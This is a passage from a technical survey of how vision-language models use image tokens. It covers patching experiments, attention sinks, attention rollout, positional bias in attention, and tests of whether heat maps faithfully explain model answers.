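*Getting to the Point* (2026) also found two stages in counting. The answer depended first on the image tokens and then on information already in the text. But the paper patched only the image tokens, so its results can't show whether that information was in the question tokens or at the final position.

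Bhutani and colleagues tested seven models on questions that each model answered correctly with a clean photograph but wrongly with a blurred, noisy or dark version. They replaced the degraded image tokens with clean ones at different depths and looked for the layer at which this corrected only half as many answers as it did at the input. On MMBench, this was about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 26 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B. On GQA, Gemma reached this halfway point four layers earlier. The depth at which the image stops mattering evidently varies between models and benchmarks, even as a fraction of a model's layers.

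The study also compared this with a knockout that blocked all later text from attending to the image. In Gemma on MMBench, half of the image-dependent answers survived when the block started at layer 22, yet clean image tokens could still repair many wrong answers up to layer 26. This gap would be expected if a model can do without the image tokens before it stops using them. The evidence is thin, because one of the three types of degradation was inconclusive and the gap disappeared on GQA. In LLaVA-1.5, both methods put the cutoff at about layer 10.

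### What patching can miss

Patching the question tokens makes their information conflict with that in the image tokens. The result shows which source has more influence on the output during a conflict, but the other may still contribute when the two are consistent.

Suppose the image tokens normally add 6 points to the score of "circle" relative to "square", and the question tokens add 3, for a lead of 9. Swapped question tokens instead add 3 points to "square", so "circle" still leads by 3 and has a probability of 0.95. The restoration score is only about 0.05 and every answer follows the image, even though the question tokens normally supply a third of the lead.

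Comparing the scores before the softmax would reveal this contribution. Wang and Xu saw such an effect in InternVL3-8B. With the step-by-step prompt, their vectors changed the chosen option no more often than random vectors did, but raised the intended option's score by 0.42 points more.

A patched run also combines states that would never occur together, such as a circle in the image tokens and a square in the question tokens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that unnatural states can activate pathways that are inactive in normal use. If so, patching could have the same problem as knockouts, though using states from real images probably makes it less severe.

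Adding vectors carries more risk. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) shows that changing a state along a single direction can activate a dormant pathway and so make an unused direction look important. Kang and colleagues scaled their spatial IDs to five times the length of the state they modified, according to their description. Random vectors of this size reversed 29.5% of judgments, which suggests considerable disruption.

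The evidence on routes comes mostly from short answers to simple questions. Salazar and colleagues tested three tasks and scored a single answer token. As a check, they supplied the beginning of a longer answer, such as "The dog is located at the", and found the same routes at the next word. They didn't test captions or multi-step reasoning, where the model writes all the text itself and could use different routes for different words.

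## When attention weights mislead

An attention map takes one run of the model, whereas knockouts and causal patching take many. But the map explains an answer only if positions that get more attention also pass on more information, and researchers have found several situations in which they don't.

### The debate over text models

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this premise on small recurrent networks that classified texts, compared sentences and answered questions. Each network had one attention layer, which gave every word a weight. These weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. They then searched for other weights for the same input and often found very different ones that gave almost the same prediction. They argued that the original weights can't be the reason for a prediction if quite different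 weights would have produced the same one.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each input, which doesn't show that a trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. It did better with the original weights, so those weights had captured something about which words mattered. On some datasets, though, giving every word the same weight hardly lowered accuracy, so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions.

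These networks had a single attention layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each and a residual stream that bypasses them, so a token's attention weight can fail to reflect its influence in many more ways.

### Image tokens as attention sinks

The softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to copy. Language models tend to put the spare weight on attention sinks, such as the first token of the input. *See What You Are Told* (Seil Kang et al., 2025) found that some image tokens are also sinks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps, the same few patches stayed bright whether the word was "knife" or "cup".

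These tokens have extreme values in the same few places of the hidden state as the first token does. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the places are numbers 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. The test for a sink compares the larger of the two with the typical size of all the numbers in the state:

φ(x) = max(|x[1415]|, |x[2533]|) / √(average of x[d]² over all d)

A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. This threshold is high, because a single number must account for about 10% of the vector's squared length (400/4,096). The extreme values appear in layer 2 and last until the end of the network.

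Seil Kang and colleagues blocked the text from attending to these image tokens and saw little change in performance. Blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered performance considerably. The result of that control is surprising, since Chen and colleagues could discard a random half of the image with little loss. But the finding that sinks are dispensable doesn't depend on the control.

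They also describe the sinks as mostly background, but on Pascal VOC that was true of 82.9% of all image tokens, compared with 90.5% of the sinks.

Models need the attention weight on sinks even if they can do without the information there. In a further experiment, Seil Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on text and image sinks to the other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that already focused on non-sink parts of the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero. Weight on a sink limits how much a head copies from other tokens, and many heads evidently need that limit.

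Dengjia Zhang and colleagues studied why some image tokens become sinks, which they define as tokens that receive at least 100 times the average attention per image token and lie outside the object the question is about. In seven of the ten models they tested, one to five sinks per image received between 24% and 81% of the attention to the image in the layer where they were strongest. Replacing the question with a generic prompt changed the set of sinks very little.

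The keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink, so queries that match the text sink also match them. In layer 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers, removing this direction from the keys cut the tokens' share of image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key brought their share to 97%.

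Dengjia Zhang and colleagues then corrected the keys in every layer of four models. The freed attention went back to the text sink, not to the rest of the image. Accuracy on V\*, a test about small details in large photographs, changed by no more than three points. However, the most-attended image token, which was never on the object in question before the correction, was on it afterward in 16% to 72% of the images, depending on the model, even though the object takes up less than 1% of the image tokens. As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, very different attention produced almost the same output.

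### Sinks with information about the whole image

Not all sinks start in the language model. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, studied image tokens that already have unusually long vectors when they leave the vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B has about three to five of them per image. They get 1.13% of the attention each, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token and 1.27% for a sink that arises in the language model. (These must be shares of the attention within the image, because 570 ordinary tokens at 0.15% already add up to about 87%.)

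The encoder's sinks have their extreme values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, so the test that uses dimensions 1415 and 2533 isn't designed to find them. Luo and colleagues suspect that earlier work mixed up the two kinds of sink. This could explain why one paper finds sinks uninformative and another finds them informative.

To find out what the encoder's sinks contain, Luo and colleagues passed the image tokens through the language model without letting any token attend to them, then translated the results into words. In 300 pictures of cats, the sinks produced words about cats far more often than other image tokens did. Some difference is expected, since many ordinary tokens come from patches without a cat. But inside the encoder, the sinks also had attention links to patches throughout the foreground or background, whereas ordinary tokens were linked mainly to their neighbors.

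They then ran the model on 600 questions with either only the encoder's sinks or only the other image tokens. With only the sinks, the model did well on a group of questions about simple pictures, while removing them helped with local details in complex ones. The benchmarks included ScienceQA, where a model can answer many questions without the image, so measuring how much the sinks contributed would require a run with no image tokens.

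The model doesn't seem to get its general information about an image from these tokens alone, because Zhi Zhang and colleagues still found the early flow from image to question when they excluded patches with unusually long vectors.

The same high attention weight on an empty patch of sky can therefore mean either that the head is copying almost nothing or that it is copying a summary of the whole picture that the encoder stored at that position.

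### Weight times value

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so what it copies from a token depends on both. Suppose value vectors have only two numbers, and a head attends to a patch of sky and a patch of shirt:

| Image token | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.60 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.06 |
| Shirt | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.20) | 0.20 |

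The sky gets 12 times as much attention, but the shirt contributes more than three times as much to the output.

Jha and Kim (2026), in *CAPA*, use this idea to rank image tokens. For the token at position j, they add up the contributions from all heads of a layer and take the length of the sum:

C(j) = length of [sum over h of A_h(i,j) × v_h(j) × W_h]

Here i is the attending position, and W_h is the matrix that maps head h's output back into the residual stream. Adding the vectors before taking the length lets contributions from different heads cancel if they point in opposite directions.

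Visual sinks contribute much less to the attention output than their share of attention suggests. In layer 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B, Dengjia Zhang and colleagues found that the sinks received 70% of the attention paid to the image, but the vector they contributed was only 11% as long as the attention output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the typical image token's. Across the four models with corrected keys, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention paid to the image, and their contribution was 3% to 16% as long as the output.

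The text sink's contribution, by contrast, was 66% as long as the output in the same layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, because the sink's large attention weight makes up for its short value vector. But the sink is the first token of the input, so it holds no information from the image.

Similar attention patterns can work differently in different models, as Gemma 4 shows. In most of its layers, a position can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens then take 63% to 81% of the image's attention in the layers where they are strongest. These tokens have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of those layers. Removing their contribution drastically changed the direction of the output, whereas it barely changed in the other models with sinks.

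Jha and Kim also report that, within each of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, some image tokens that pass the φ ≥ 20 test contribute almost nothing ("probability dumps") and others contribute a lot ("structural anchors"). They say that removing the anchors makes the model's representations collapse. Seil Kang and colleagues had found that visual sinks contribute less than other image tokens on average, which is compatible with Jha and Kim's findings if the anchors are a minority.

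Ranking by contribution also improves pruning. When Jha and Kim pruned LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens in an early layer, accuracy on TextVQA was 46.7% with their ranking and 42.6% with FastV's, compared with 48.6% for the unpruned model. When they pruned in a late layer, the accuracies with the two rankings differed by only one point.

Still, a long contribution may not affect the answer. If the lead of "Yellow" over "Blue" depends only on the first number of the output in the table, the sky's small contribution determines the lead and the shirt's has no effect. A contribution's effect depends on its direction as well as its length, and finding out which directions affect the answer requires a gradient or an intervention.

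### Position and padding

Attention also depends on a token's position. Endo and colleagues found that FastV's ranking favors the bottom of the image partly because of the position embedding. Luan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, averaged attention maps over 1,000 samples from a captioning dataset and TextVQA. The two tasks produced almost identical patterns in the same layer, with the highest attention near the end of the image sequence. Because the pattern is so similar across such different tasks, it is a poor guide to what any one question requires.

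Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, correct for this by treating the attention on image token i as a product of a position effect and a content effect. They fit an exponential curve to the attention at each position over many images, then divide by it:

corrected attention(i) = a(i) / [μ × exp(σ × i/N)]

N is the number of image tokens, and σ measures how strongly attention is skewed toward later ones. With an invented σ of 2, the curve is about 7.4 times as high at the end of the image as at the beginning. If a patch at the top gets 0.2% of the attention and one at the bottom gets 1%, the bottom patch looks five times as important. After the correction, the top patch scores about 1.5 times as high as the bottom one.

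Padding can also make attention weights misleading. Some software adds blank borders to make a photograph square before encoding it. For a 4:3 photograph, a quarter of the square is blank, which would be 144 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that the model often gives these blank tokens high attention, so they set the scores of padding tokens to zero.

With both corrections, pruning methods that rank tokens by attention kept better ones. These are results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 128 image tokens:

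| Method | POPE | GQA | TextVQA | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 85.9 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| FastV | 72.0 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| FastV, corrected | 83.1 | 59.3 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| SparseVLM | 85.0 | 58.4 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| SparseVLM, corrected | 85.4 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 62.4 |

On POPE, the corrections recovered 11.1 of the 13.9 points that FastV had lost. SparseVLM, which ranks image tokens by the attention they get from selected words of the text, had much less to gain.

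Dividing by an average removes the bias, but it also removes some justified attention if, for example, the objects people ask about tend to be in the lower half of photographs. Luan and colleagues instead multiply the attention by a bell-shaped mask that favors the center, reasoning that photographs usually have their main content there. That may help a pruning method, but a map made with such a mask would partly show where photographers put things.

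The bias can also favor the top of the image. The average maps that Fu and colleagues drew for Qwen3-VL-8B usually peaked at the top-left image token, and a curve that rises steadily toward the end can't correct for that. A position correction needs to be fitted to each model, and probably to each layer.

### Patches that hold more than themselves

A heat map places each token's score over the patch the token came from, but the encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the image. Each layer of the language model can then add more from earlier tokens. If each layer replaced 5% of a token's state with information from other positions, only 36% of the state that entered the language model would remain after 20 layers.

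This problem is limited in practice because information about an object stays largely in the tokens for its patches. Neo and colleagues could make most correct answers wrong by replacing only an object's tokens and their neighbors. But an attention map can't show that information about an object's position spreads well beyond its patches, or that the encoder's sink tokens hold information about the whole image.

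Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), is an attempt to trace attention back to the original inputs. It averages the heads in each layer, then averages the resulting table A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream carrying a position's own state forward. Finally, it multiplies the tables of all L layers:

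B(l) = ½A(l) + ½I

rollout = B(L) × … × B(2) × B(1)

Suppose the question token "shirt" places 50% of its attention on an image patch in layer 1, and the final position places 40% of its attention on "shirt" in layer 2. Rollout halves both weights, so this path adds 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 to the patch's rollout score. Rollout can therefore capture the path from the patch through "shirt" to the final position, which a map of the final position's attention leaves out.

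Attention rollout has the same problems as the raw weights, and multiplying them across layers makes some of these problems worse. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Suppose every other position gives the first token half of its attention in each of 20 layers. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix to account for residual connections, so a quarter of the remaining weight moves to the first token per layer. After 20 layers, only 0.3% is left for all other tokens, including those of the photograph and the question.

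The causal mask also creates a bias toward early tokens, even without sinks. Suppose an input has 640 positions, with LLaVA-1.5's image at positions 36 to 611, and each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. After only two layers, rollout gives the top-left patch about 2.4 times the score of the bottom-right patch. The mask alone causes this difference, because more positions can attend to an early token, which puts it on more paths.

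Rollout ignores value vectors and feed-forward steps, and it assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, measured how much each kind of step changes the structure of the hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 2. Across 15 models, feed-forward steps scored 0.21, while attention steps scored 0.06, about the same as the position embedding alone. They conclude that attention mostly rearranges existing information, while the feed-forward steps add new features. On this account, rollout tracks where information moves but not how the model transforms it.

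### Replacing the weights with noise

Xi and colleagues also replaced some attention scores with random numbers. With noise in layers 1 to 27, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on POPE rose from 86.13% to 87.40%. With noise only in layers 18 to 23, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 74.38% to 75.02%. Fixed patterns, based on the vision encoder's attention or on how much detail each patch contains, worked about as well. They conclude that much of the attention computation for images is redundant.

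According to the appendix, noise replaced only some of the heads in these layers, which makes the result look less sweeping. Xi and colleagues ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to tokens outside the image and replaced one band of the ranking. The band that matches the main results covers 30% of the heads in these layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and 60% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. That is about 29%, 7.5% and 11% of all heads in the models, respectively.

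They tested other choices on VMC-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with layers counted from 0:

| Model | Intact | Chosen heads and layers | All heads in the same layers | Same share of heads in early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.3 | 74.8 (layers 1–27) | 71.0 | not reported |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.7 | 50.7 (layers 18–23) | 47.1 | 36.3 (layers 2–7) |
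| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.8 | 67.8 (layers 21–27) | 30.1 | 52.1 (layers 0–6) |

Replacing all heads in the last seven layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B brought its score close to chance, assuming the questions have four options. Noise in the early layers also harmed both LLaVA models much more than noise in the later layers did. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored slightly higher with noise in layers 14 to 25 than it did intact, while noise in ranges that began at layer 12 or earlier lowered its score. This roughly fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the model does not need any image tokens after layer 16.

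Xi and colleagues chose the heads and layers by comparing scores on VMC-Bench. Selection alone would probably improve scores on that benchmark somewhat, which is enough to explain the small gains.

It is also unclear which scores the noise replaced. The paper attributes the harm from replacing some sets of heads to disrupted text representations, which suggests that the noise also replaced scores between text tokens. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B still reached 71.0% with all heads replaced in 27 of its 28 layers, and it is hard to see how a model could understand a question if its words attended to one another at random. If the noise affected only the attention between image tokens, the result would not be evidence about the text's attention to the image, which is what most maps show.

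A head can still pass on visual information when its attention scores are random noise. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 before the softmax, the resulting weights vary between tokens, but the head still averages over the equivalent of about 212 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens. This average is a blurred summary of the picture, which may be all these heads need to provide for many benchmark questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the same issue for text with their equal-weights test.

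The experiment shows that the model can reach its usual score without the precise attention patterns of the heads and layers that tolerate noise. A map of those patterns is therefore weak evidence of why the model gave an answer. But the model can get the same score while answering individual questions differently, and other heads may compensate for the ones that were replaced, so the intact model may still use these patterns.

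### What corrected maps recover

Correcting attention helps most when the goal is to find an object. When a model became uncertain during its reasoning, Dengjia Zhang and colleagues used attention maps to choose a part of the picture to enlarge. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the enlarged part missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and 10% with the corrected one. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, this enlargement raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 points with the corrected one.

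Ignoring the brightest tokens works less well than correcting the keys. In the three Qwen3-based models with strong sinks, it recovered less than half as much. In InternVL3-8B, which has hardly any sinks, 85% of the tokens above the threshold were on the object itself, so ignoring them removed the object the map was supposed to find.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the correction. Qwen3-VL-8B's raw map peaked on the object in 80% of the images in its best layer, but in none of them in layer 30, where the sinks were strongest. Finding the best layer this way requires knowing where the objects are, but Fu and colleagues' score can rank layers without labels.

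A map that highlights the object doesn't show that attention to it determined the answer. When Dengjia Zhang and colleagues corrected the keys, the object didn't gain any attention. It became the brightest spot because attention to the sinks fell. They also moved the sinks' attention to the rest of the image. This raised attention to the object by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B, but accuracy stayed flat. Seil Kang and colleagues got small improvements from a similar change, but they also redistributed attention from the text sinks and changed only selected heads.

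## Testing whether a heat map is faithful

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reflects what determined the output. Suppose the model correctly answers "Yellow" and a heat map highlights the man's shirt. Most people would find the map convincing, but it is unfaithful if the model got the color from the SUV.

A faithful map can also look wrong. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answered "clay" when asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed. People looked at the player, but Shen's map highlighted the orange surface and the lines, which are good evidence for that answer.

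Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness, because it only requires people to mark where the object is. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) evaluated LLaVA-CAM with the overlap test that Li and colleagues had used for Token Activation Map on Qwen2-VL-2B's captions. LLaVA-CAM's overlap with the objects' outlines was 24.8%, about three times that of raw attention. So LLaVA-CAM is better than raw attention at finding objects, but this test doesn't check whether the model used them.

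*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with a reward for keeping its map inside boxes that people drew, and treats high overlap as a sign of faithful reasoning. The share of the map inside the boxes rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, but such training could change the map without making it better explain why the model gave its answer.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) examined three text-only models that judged how two sentences relate logically. It detected no correlation between how well an explanation matched the words people had marked and its score on a faithfulness test. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a correlation weaker than 0.14.

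### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests of faithfulness change the image and see what happens to the answer. A deletion test works like this:

1. Run the model on the full image and keep its answer.
2. Rank the patches by their value on the map, brightest first.
3. Cover the top few percent, for example with gray or with a blurred copy of the picture.
4. Run the model again and measure the probability it now gives to the original answer.
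5. Cover more patches and repeat.

A deletion test removes the brightest patches first. If the map is faithful, the probability of the model's answer should drop quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the brightest patches first, so the probability should rise quickly.

Answers differ in how probable they are to begin with and in how much they depend on the image. Shen and Gong and colleagues therefore rescale the log-probability, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

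score = [log p(altered image) − log p(blank image)] / [log p(full image) − log p(blank image)]

The score is 1 for the full image and 0 for the blank one (Shen uses a blurred image instead). Here is an invented deletion test in which the average log-probability is −0.4 with the full image and −2.4 with the blank one:

| Patches covered | Log-probability, map's order | Score | Log-probability, random order | Score |
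|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.4 | 1.00 | −0.4 | 1.00 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| 20% | −1.4 | 0.50 | −0.7 | 0.85 |
| 30% | −1.8 | 0.30 | −0.8 | 0.80 |

Shen summarizes a curve by its average height, which is the area under it divided by the range covered. With straight lines between the points, the average is 0.65 for the map and 0.90 for the random order. The map is informative here because its curve is lower than the random one, which the 0.65 alone would not show.

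Deletion and insertion tests can give different results. When two patches hold the same evidence, covering one barely lowers the score, but restoring one to a blank picture raises it a lot. Scores can also be negative if a few restored patches make the answer less likely than it is with no picture.

### Attention against class-activation maps

Shen tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on open-ended questions about photographs for which at least three people had marked where they looked. The table gives the average heights of the curves over the first 5%, 15% and 30% of patches. In each cell, the first number is for deletion (lower is better) and the second for insertion (higher is better):

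| Map | First 5% | First 15% | First 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.904 / 0.081 | 0.813 / 0.115 | 0.723 / 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.975 / −0.089 | 0.945 / 0.032 | 0.901 / 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 / 0.027 | 0.872 / 0.124 | 0.782 / 0.251 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 / 0.134 | 0.718 / 0.276 | 0.617 / 0.424 |
| Human attention | 0.852 / 0.149 | 0.707 / 0.344 | 0.589 / 0.502 |

Shen's own method, GLIMPSE, combines attention weights with positive gradients across all layers. Rollout did worse than raw attention at every point. The human maps did best throughout, although they contain no information about the model. So plausibility is of some use as a guide to what the model uses, at least on average. On questions like these, the model seems to depend mostly on the parts of the picture that people look at.

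Gong and colleagues ran similar tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the normalized score in percent after covering or restoring 30% of the pixels:

| Map | Deletion: COCO, OpenPSG, GranDf | Insertion: COCO, OpenPSG, GranDf |
|---|---|---|
| CAM and Grad-CAM | 78.3, 76.6, 74.1 | 28.0, 16.1, 23.0 |
| Raw attention | 73.5, 68.7, 66.6 | 16.0, 10.6, 15.9 |
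| Attention rollout | 58.5, 59.3, 58.9 | 38.4, 24.4, 26.0 |
| Relevance propagation | 52.9, 58.5, 44.6 | 45.7, 39.7, 30.4 |
| Token Activation Map | 73.3, 69.8, 66.9 | 45.2, 30.9, 36.9 |
| Gong and colleagues' method | 50.3, 49.1, 49.2 | 45.2, 35.9, 36.6 |

Relevance propagation works backward through the layers to divide the answer's score among the inputs. Gong and colleagues' method adds up what each image token contributes directly to the position predicting a word, and ignores what reaches that position through other tokens.

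Class-activation maps did worse than raw attention in all nine deletion comparisons (three datasets at 5%, 15% and 30%) and better in all nine insertion comparisons. Shen's results are similar for deletion, but for insertion the two methods are nearly tied at 15% and 30%. Neither kind of map is clearly more faithful. Raw attention may do better at deletion and worse at insertion because it tends to produce scattered bright dots. Covering the dots would hide small parts of many objects, but showing only the dots on a blank canvas gives the model little to recognize.

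The two studies disagree about rollout. It was among the worst methods in Shen's study but beat raw attention in all six comparisons in the table above. The studies used models of different sizes, different pictures and different fill-ins, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

These results also don't apply directly to LLaVA-CAM, which uses features and gradients from inside each layer. Both studies computed Grad-CAM at the end of the network, which is why CAM and Grad-CAM have identical scores in the second table.

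### LLaVA-CAM's own scores

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Ruoyu Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares LLaVA-CAM with the paper's own method, EAGLE, which divides the picture into regions and searches by trial for the best order in which to add them. At each step, EAGLE adds the region that makes the answer most probable when the model sees only the chosen regions, and least probable when it sees only the others. With 64 regions, this takes 2,080 runs of the model.

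These are the areas under the full curves for captions, using average probabilities without rescaling:

| Model | LLaVA-CAM: insertion | LLaVA-CAM: deletion | EAGLE: insertion | EAGLE: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.530 | 0.532 | 0.597 | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.498 | 0.556 | 0.648 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.561 | 0.546 | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.612 | 0.624 | 0.767 | 0.465 |

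If both tests use the same fill-in, a random order would on average give equal areas for insertion and deletion, because restoring a random 30% of the picture leaves the same kind of image as covering a random 70%. LLaVA-CAM's result is very close to random on LLaVA-1.5 and looks worse than random on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On questions about images, its two areas differed by no more than 0.011 in any of the four models.

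EAGLE was almost certain to score best, because it optimizes nearly the same quantities that the tests measure. Its scores still show that the image regions can be ordered much better than LLaVA-CAM orders them, so LLaVA-CAM's weak results can't be due to every region mattering equally. But LLaVA-CAM produces a separate map for each layer, and Ruoyu Chen and colleagues report one score per model, so the maps from some layers may be better than the table suggests.

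Liang and colleagues tested individual object words. They kept the rest of the caption fixed, covered the top 30% of the picture and measured the drop in the word's log-probability:

| Model | CAM | Token Activation Map | Liang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.96 | 2.18 | 2.40 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.44 | 1.79 | 2.20 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.48 | 2.02 | 2.27 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.68 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

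If the logarithms are natural, CAM's ranking cut the word's probability to about 14% of its original value in Qwen2-VL-2B, but only to 62% in InternVL2.5-8B. A mapping method that works well on one model may work poorly on another. Liang and colleagues' method averages maps from resized copies of the picture and subtracts the part shared with the maps of earlier words.

All four papers propose a method and test it against older ones, and in each the new method mostly does better. This is a reason to trust the comparisons between the older methods more than the new methods' margins over them, although researchers with a competing method chose the layer and settings for both.

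### What the fill-in does

A photograph with a third of its patches blacked out looks unlike the training data, so the model's answer may change because the picture is strange rather than because the covered patches contained evidence for the answer.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. They used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes, and compared four ways of removing patches. Three replace the pixels with a fixed value. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels alone and stops the network from attending to the selected patches. These are some of the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better:

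| Ranking | Black | Image's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method performs about as well as chance, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, does slightly worse. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps clearly beat the random order. Poolpol and colleagues blame fixed fill-ins in general, but the choice of value also seems to matter, since the minimum-intensity fill in the table separates the methods from chance quite well. Their black and white values lay far outside the range of real scans.

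Attention masking would be harder to use in LLaVA-1.5. Its vision encoder mixes information between patches, so one would have to mask a patch in the encoder as well as in the language model.

The study also suggests that much of the success of class-activation maps comes from computing them for the specific output being explained. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475. Last-layer attention, which isn't tied to any class, scored 0.407.

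### Comparison with chance

Shen et al., Gong et al., Ruoyu Chen et al. and Liang et al. include no random-order baseline in their results tables, so a reader can't tell whether the weaker methods beat chance.

Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations of seven text-only models on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest and measured how much of the prediction survived. They then did the same with 50 random sets of words. An explanation's win rate is the share of these random sets that it beats, so 50% is chance.

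The win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 settings. Of these 18, 14 used gradients and four used attention. The gradients often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. A few of the 18 were too close to chance to call worse than random (49.4% and 49.6%, for example), but the lowest was 29.5%.

The choice of fill-in also affected this result. For Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples.

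For images, randomly scattered patches may be too weak a control. Covering 30% of a photograph with scattered squares leaves part of every object visible, while covering the area highlighted by a smooth heat map may hide one object completely. A fairer control would cover regions of similar shape, for instance by shifting the map to another part of the picture or using the map of a different photograph.

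Some attention maps do beat chance by a wide margin. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested the attention of a component that picks out image regions for a multimodal model. It reports that covering those regions lowered accuracy on V\*, the test about small details, from 83.8% to 36.5%, while covering as many random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. But no model can answer a question about a small object that has been covered, so the result shows only that the attention map finds the object, as a good object detector would.

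In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) also covered each of the 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn, rather than using the heat map to choose which to cover, and recorded how much the answer's lead changed. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model, the rank correlation between a patch's score and the size of this change was −0.26 for both raw attention and rollout, and −0.24 for attention multiplied by gradients. Covering patches with higher scores therefore tended to change the lead slightly less.

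On a different set of X-rays, the brightest point of the attention-times-gradient map fell inside the radiologists' outline in up to half of the cases, so these maps can look reasonable while failing the causal test. However, covering one patch at a time misses evidence that several patches share, and on another dataset the correlation for raw attention was slightly positive (0.06). The results suggest that attention in this model is a poor guide to which patches matter.

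### Randomizing the weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again, which doesn't require altering the image. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this check necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still be uninformative.

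Researchers often randomize a model's layers one after another, starting at the output, and compare the maps at each stage. *Playing the network backward* (2026) does this for a vision transformer, comparing the maps by the rank correlation of their values and the similarity of their local edges. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of an image classifier and found that one method's maps barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. It also notes that other researchers have found shortcomings in checks that start from the output.

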